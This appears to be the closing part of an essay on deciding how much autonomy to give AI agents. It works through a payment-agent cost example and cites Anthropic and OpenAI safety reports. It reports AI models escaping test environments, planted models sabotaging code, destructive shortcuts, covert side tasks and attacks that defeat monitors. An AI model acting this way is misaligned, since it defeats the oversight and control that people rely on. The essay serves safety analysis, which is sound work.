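| The same benchmark with 200,000 harmless tokens before and after | 32% |
| The best attack strategy that a METR tester found | about 0% |
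| Ordinary internal use | 1% |

Anthropic considers the 32% less relevant because in practice the monitor runs many times during a long transcript. Anthropic also thinks Mythos Preview was unlikely to find the best attack strategy without being told it. Even so, someone who knew only the first row would badly overestimate how well the monitor works on long runs.

Anthropic has also tested its audits on models with planted faults. In one exercise, an auditor and an AI assistant identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to undermine it, without flagging two harmless ones. In the latest exercise, the audit missed a model that inserted bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file, though the transcript monitor caught the behaviour. Similarly, a tool's success at finding faults in domestic invoices would give the payment company little evidence that it can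 find them in foreign ones.

### Forecasts set the scope

A forecast of where the agent will fail is more useful than a yes-or-no flag, because the company can restrict the agent in those cases instead of reviewing everything. If the clerk reviews only foreign-currency invoices, the reviews cost $250 per 1,000 payments.

However, the description has to be nearly complete. If the agent definitely has such a region and the description covers 80% of it, the agent would still get about 1% of the unreviewed payments wrong, four times the 0.25% limit. The description would have to cover about 95% of the region to bring that error rate below the limit. None of the forecasting methods described so far has shown this coverage for a large agent.

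Listing what the agent may do is therefore safer than listing what it may not. The company could let the agent pay domestic invoices from established suppliers, where it has a long record, and send everything else to the clerk. The clerk then reviews an unfamiliar invoice even if nobody foresaw the problem with it.

Anthropic adopted a version of this after the 2026 incidents. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) asks outside testers to state in every prompt which targets, actions and networks are in scope. It also asks them to confirm that the task is solvable and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"), since a description can turn out to be false. These rules address mixed signs about what was real and the lack of a permitted solution, two conditions under which agents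 failed in the incidents.

### Warnings trigger a handover

Scope limits do not help when an agent fails at a task it normally does well. For those failures, the company could use a monitor that checks each payment before it goes out. Suppose the monitor flags 80% of wrong payments and 10% of correct ones. With the original failure rate of 0.5%, the clerk would review about 104 of every 1,000 payments, and the agent would get 0.11% of the others wrong. Reviews and failures would cost about $2,500 per 1,000 payments, half as much as reviewing everything.

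Late alarms can undo this gain. If half of the correct alarms came after the money had left, about 0.33% of the payments that went out unreviewed would be failures, and the clerk would again have to review every payment. A monitor's score on completed runs doesn't measure whether its alarms come in time.

The company also needs to know the actual risk at each score, because the rule compares that risk with 0.25%. A high AUROC does not provide it, and a conformal threshold limits only false alarms. The handover can still work if the monitor has learned to recognise difficult invoices rather than the agent's confusion, provided the clerk can handle those invoices.

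Anthropic's new classifier for security tests has the strictest rule for handing over to a person. When it detects that a model is trying to escape its test environment or has unexpectedly reached the internet, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts someone. OpenAI, which had its own incident that July, now trains its most advanced models without internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, a central system can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That would limit an attack lasting hours, but an agent can make a payment or send an email in less time, so actions like these need a check that can block them before they run.

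### Diagnoses become tests

Investigating a failure should produce a test that the next version of the agent has to pass. In July 2026, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which a model had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. The system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones it missed to be of low severity. This shows that the safeguards work better on known problems, but it is weaker evidence about new ones.

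A test also loses its value if developers train the agent to pass it. To avoid this, when Anthropic finds a problem, it writes a simple test that recreates the problem and uses that test to compare remedies, but trains the model on different material. It keeps its audits and monitoring out of both steps, so they can still show independently whether the remedy worked.

The company did something similar when early versions of Mythos Preview took destructive shortcuts during internal use. It added training tasks that penalised such behaviour but did not try to copy the situations in which staff had seen it. If the behaviour then became rarer in those situations, the model had generalised from the new tasks.

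### Reversible and staged delegation

So far the loss has been fixed at $2,000, but the company can also change that. Suppose the bank holds each payment for a day, and cancelling a wrong one costs $40. If staff notice 90% of errors in time, the average loss falls to

0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $2,000 = $236

and the limit rises to 5/236, or 2.1%. The agent could then act alone on the original estimate of 0.5%, without any examination of its internals. If the 60% tool had flagged it, raising the estimate to 2.9%, the clerk would still have to review its payments.

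Anthropic also treats reversible and irreversible actions differently. It argues that when staff can undo the damage, a monitor that reads transcripts afterwards may need to catch only a small share of harmful actions, because one discovery leads people to look for others. It considers such monitoring unsuitable for actions that nobody can undo, and relies on measures that block them instead.

The company can also extend the agent's freedom in stages. Suppose the clerk reviews the agent's first 15 payments and finds no mistakes. An agent with the region would have a 46% chance (0.95^15) of getting all 15 right, so the chance that this agent has the region falls from 10% to 4.9%, and its expected failure rate is then about 0.245%. This $75 trial reduces the risk nearly as much as the tool that catches 60% of faulty agents. After 100 correct payments, the chance of a region is below 0.1%.

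This works only if foreign invoices already make up 5% of the payments in the trial. If the company starts buying abroad next year, a trial this year can't show how the agent will handle foreign invoices, however long it lasts. A tool that reads the agent's internals would be most useful in this case, but its detection rate would also be hardest to measure.

Some review should continue after the trial, because the simple rule treats each payment separately and ignores what reviewing one can reveal about later ones. In the example, the expected failure rate of 0.22% combines a 95.5% chance of no wrong payments in 10,000 with a 4.5% chance of about 500, which would cost $1 million. If the clerk checks a random tenth of the payments, then in the second case an average of nine wrong ones will go out before the clerk catches one and can stop the agent. This reduces the average loss in that case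 to about $18,000, and checking 1,000 payments costs at most $5,000.

OpenAI expands the use of whole models in stages and requires a review before each move to the next stage. During research, the model works in closed environments. Staff then use it under close monitoring while OpenAI tests its alignment, and customers get it only after that. This follows the same principle as the payment trial, although a model with a rare fault could pass through every stage without the fault appearing.

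### What developers currently rely on

In its April assessment, Anthropic considered separately whether Mythos Preview would attempt something harmful and whether the attempt would succeed. To judge whether the model would make an attempt, Anthropic drew on audits, internal pilot use, reviews of training tasks and data, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model could act covertly. Readings of the model's internals had a minor role. Anthropic said it was "further reassured" by a limited amount of such work on recent models. The April report has no separate subsection on exploratory interpretability work, though an earlier Anthropic risk report did.

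Evidence from inside the model mattered most for judging whether it behaved well only because it recognised tests. When researchers suppressed its internal representations of being tested, the model cooperated somewhat more with harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little. Anthropic still put more weight on pilot use, because in real work there is no test for the model to recognise. It acknowledged that ordinary work may not include the strange or extreme situations in which a fault would appear.

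A pilot is safe only if the organisation can withstand the failures it exposes. Pilot use revealed problems that Anthropic's formal evaluations had missed, including the destructive shortcuts. But Anthropic had already given the model to its staff by then, and it admits that it was "not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" at that point.

Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and also probably its riskiest, comparing it to a skilled mountain guide who takes clients on harder climbs. Likewise, under the payment rule, if a new agent fails half as often but can make payments four times as large, the expected loss per payment doubles. Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company's next assessment raised the rating for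 misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low".

Even an accurate monitor cannot reduce the risk from runs it does not cover, and the transcript monitor in the April assessment did not cover most evaluations. This gap later proved important, because that summer's incidents happened in evaluations run with outside partners. Anthropic now says that its security work had missed this gap and that it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

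Some industries require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. For the payment agent, a safety case would set out the 0.25% limit, the evidence that the agent stays below it, the measured error rates of each check, and the changes that would invalidate the argument, such as buying from a new country. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as a goal, because new capabilities make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

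A developer that writes its own safety case has a stake in its conclusion. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announces that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring on site. This arrangement could produce detection rates measured by someone other than the tool's developer, which are what the worked example most needs.

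### If written reasoning becomes less informative

Many of these safeguards depend on models reasoning in writing. Anthropic does not trust any advanced model's written reasoning to be complete. In April it argued only that there is a limit to how elaborate a hidden plan can be, because a model that leaves a many-step plan out of its written reasoning has to do the planning inside the network, without writing down intermediate results.

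The argument weakens as models learn to do more without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. As recently as August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* included more monitoring of written reasoning among the company's new safeguards.

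Training can accidentally make the problem worse. Because of a technical error, the software that scored Mythos Preview's work had access to the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes, which may have taught the model to write reasoning that scored well. In one set of tests, Mythos Preview completed a hidden side task undetected 3.8% of the time when reasoning at length, compared with about zero for earlier models. Anthropic does not know whether the error contributed to this increase.

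Lindsey concludes that tools for monitoring activations directly have become more urgent. Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises detecting misaligned thoughts that models do not write down and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It wants most of this work to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar shift at Google DeepMind towards practical problems.

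If agents' written reasoning became less informative, a good tool for reading their internals would be more valuable, but existing tools would not get any better. Suppose the payment company's check relied on written reasoning, and its detection rate fell from 60% to 30%. A second tool that reads activations, with its own 5% false-alarm rate and errors independent of the first check's, would have to catch about 39% of faulty agents for two clean results to bring the failure rate back below the limit. In the CHIVE experiments, reading activations added nothing beyond what the transcript provided, but those experiments do not show how the tools would compare if the transcript left out most of the reasoning.

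### The case for relying on tests and isolation

There is a strong case for basing permissions on how an agent behaves and how well it is isolated, and for giving readings of its internals little weight until someone has measured their error rates. A trial of 15 payments was almost as useful as a good internal tool, and anyone can count the mistakes in a trial. Isolation works even when nobody knows why an agent fails, because an agent that cannot reach the internet cannot attack an outside company, whether its problem is a mistaken belief, a wrong goal or a tendency to carry on from earlier steps.

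Isolation also makes sense when the possible loss is very large. If a failure cost $50 million and a review $5, the limit would be one failure in 10 million actions. Testers would need about 30 million successes in a row under deployment conditions to show with 95% confidence that an agent is below that limit. No current method of reading a model's internals could replace that evidence, so an organisation should either keep such actions out of the agent's reach or have a person approve each one.

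But how well isolation works also depends on its design. It failed in the Anthropic incidents because of a misconfiguration, and OpenAI's models escaped from a sealed environment through a previously unknown flaw. Anthropic had not tested its April blocking measures against the specific harms in its assessment, and thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of the measures. Many useful agents cannot work in isolation, such as one that needs access to the bank to pay invoices.

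Behavioural tests have gaps, since an agent may recognise a test and a trial may not include the cases that matter. An internal reading can help with both, mainly by giving a reason to restrict the agent. Even with the tool that catches only 30% of faulty agents, a flag raises the expected failure rate to 2.0%, eight times the limit. A clean result from that tool is not enough to let the agent act alone, because the tool misses 70% of faulty agents. If the company acts on flags, it will also restrict 5% of sound agents, at a cost of $5 a payment until a trial clears them.
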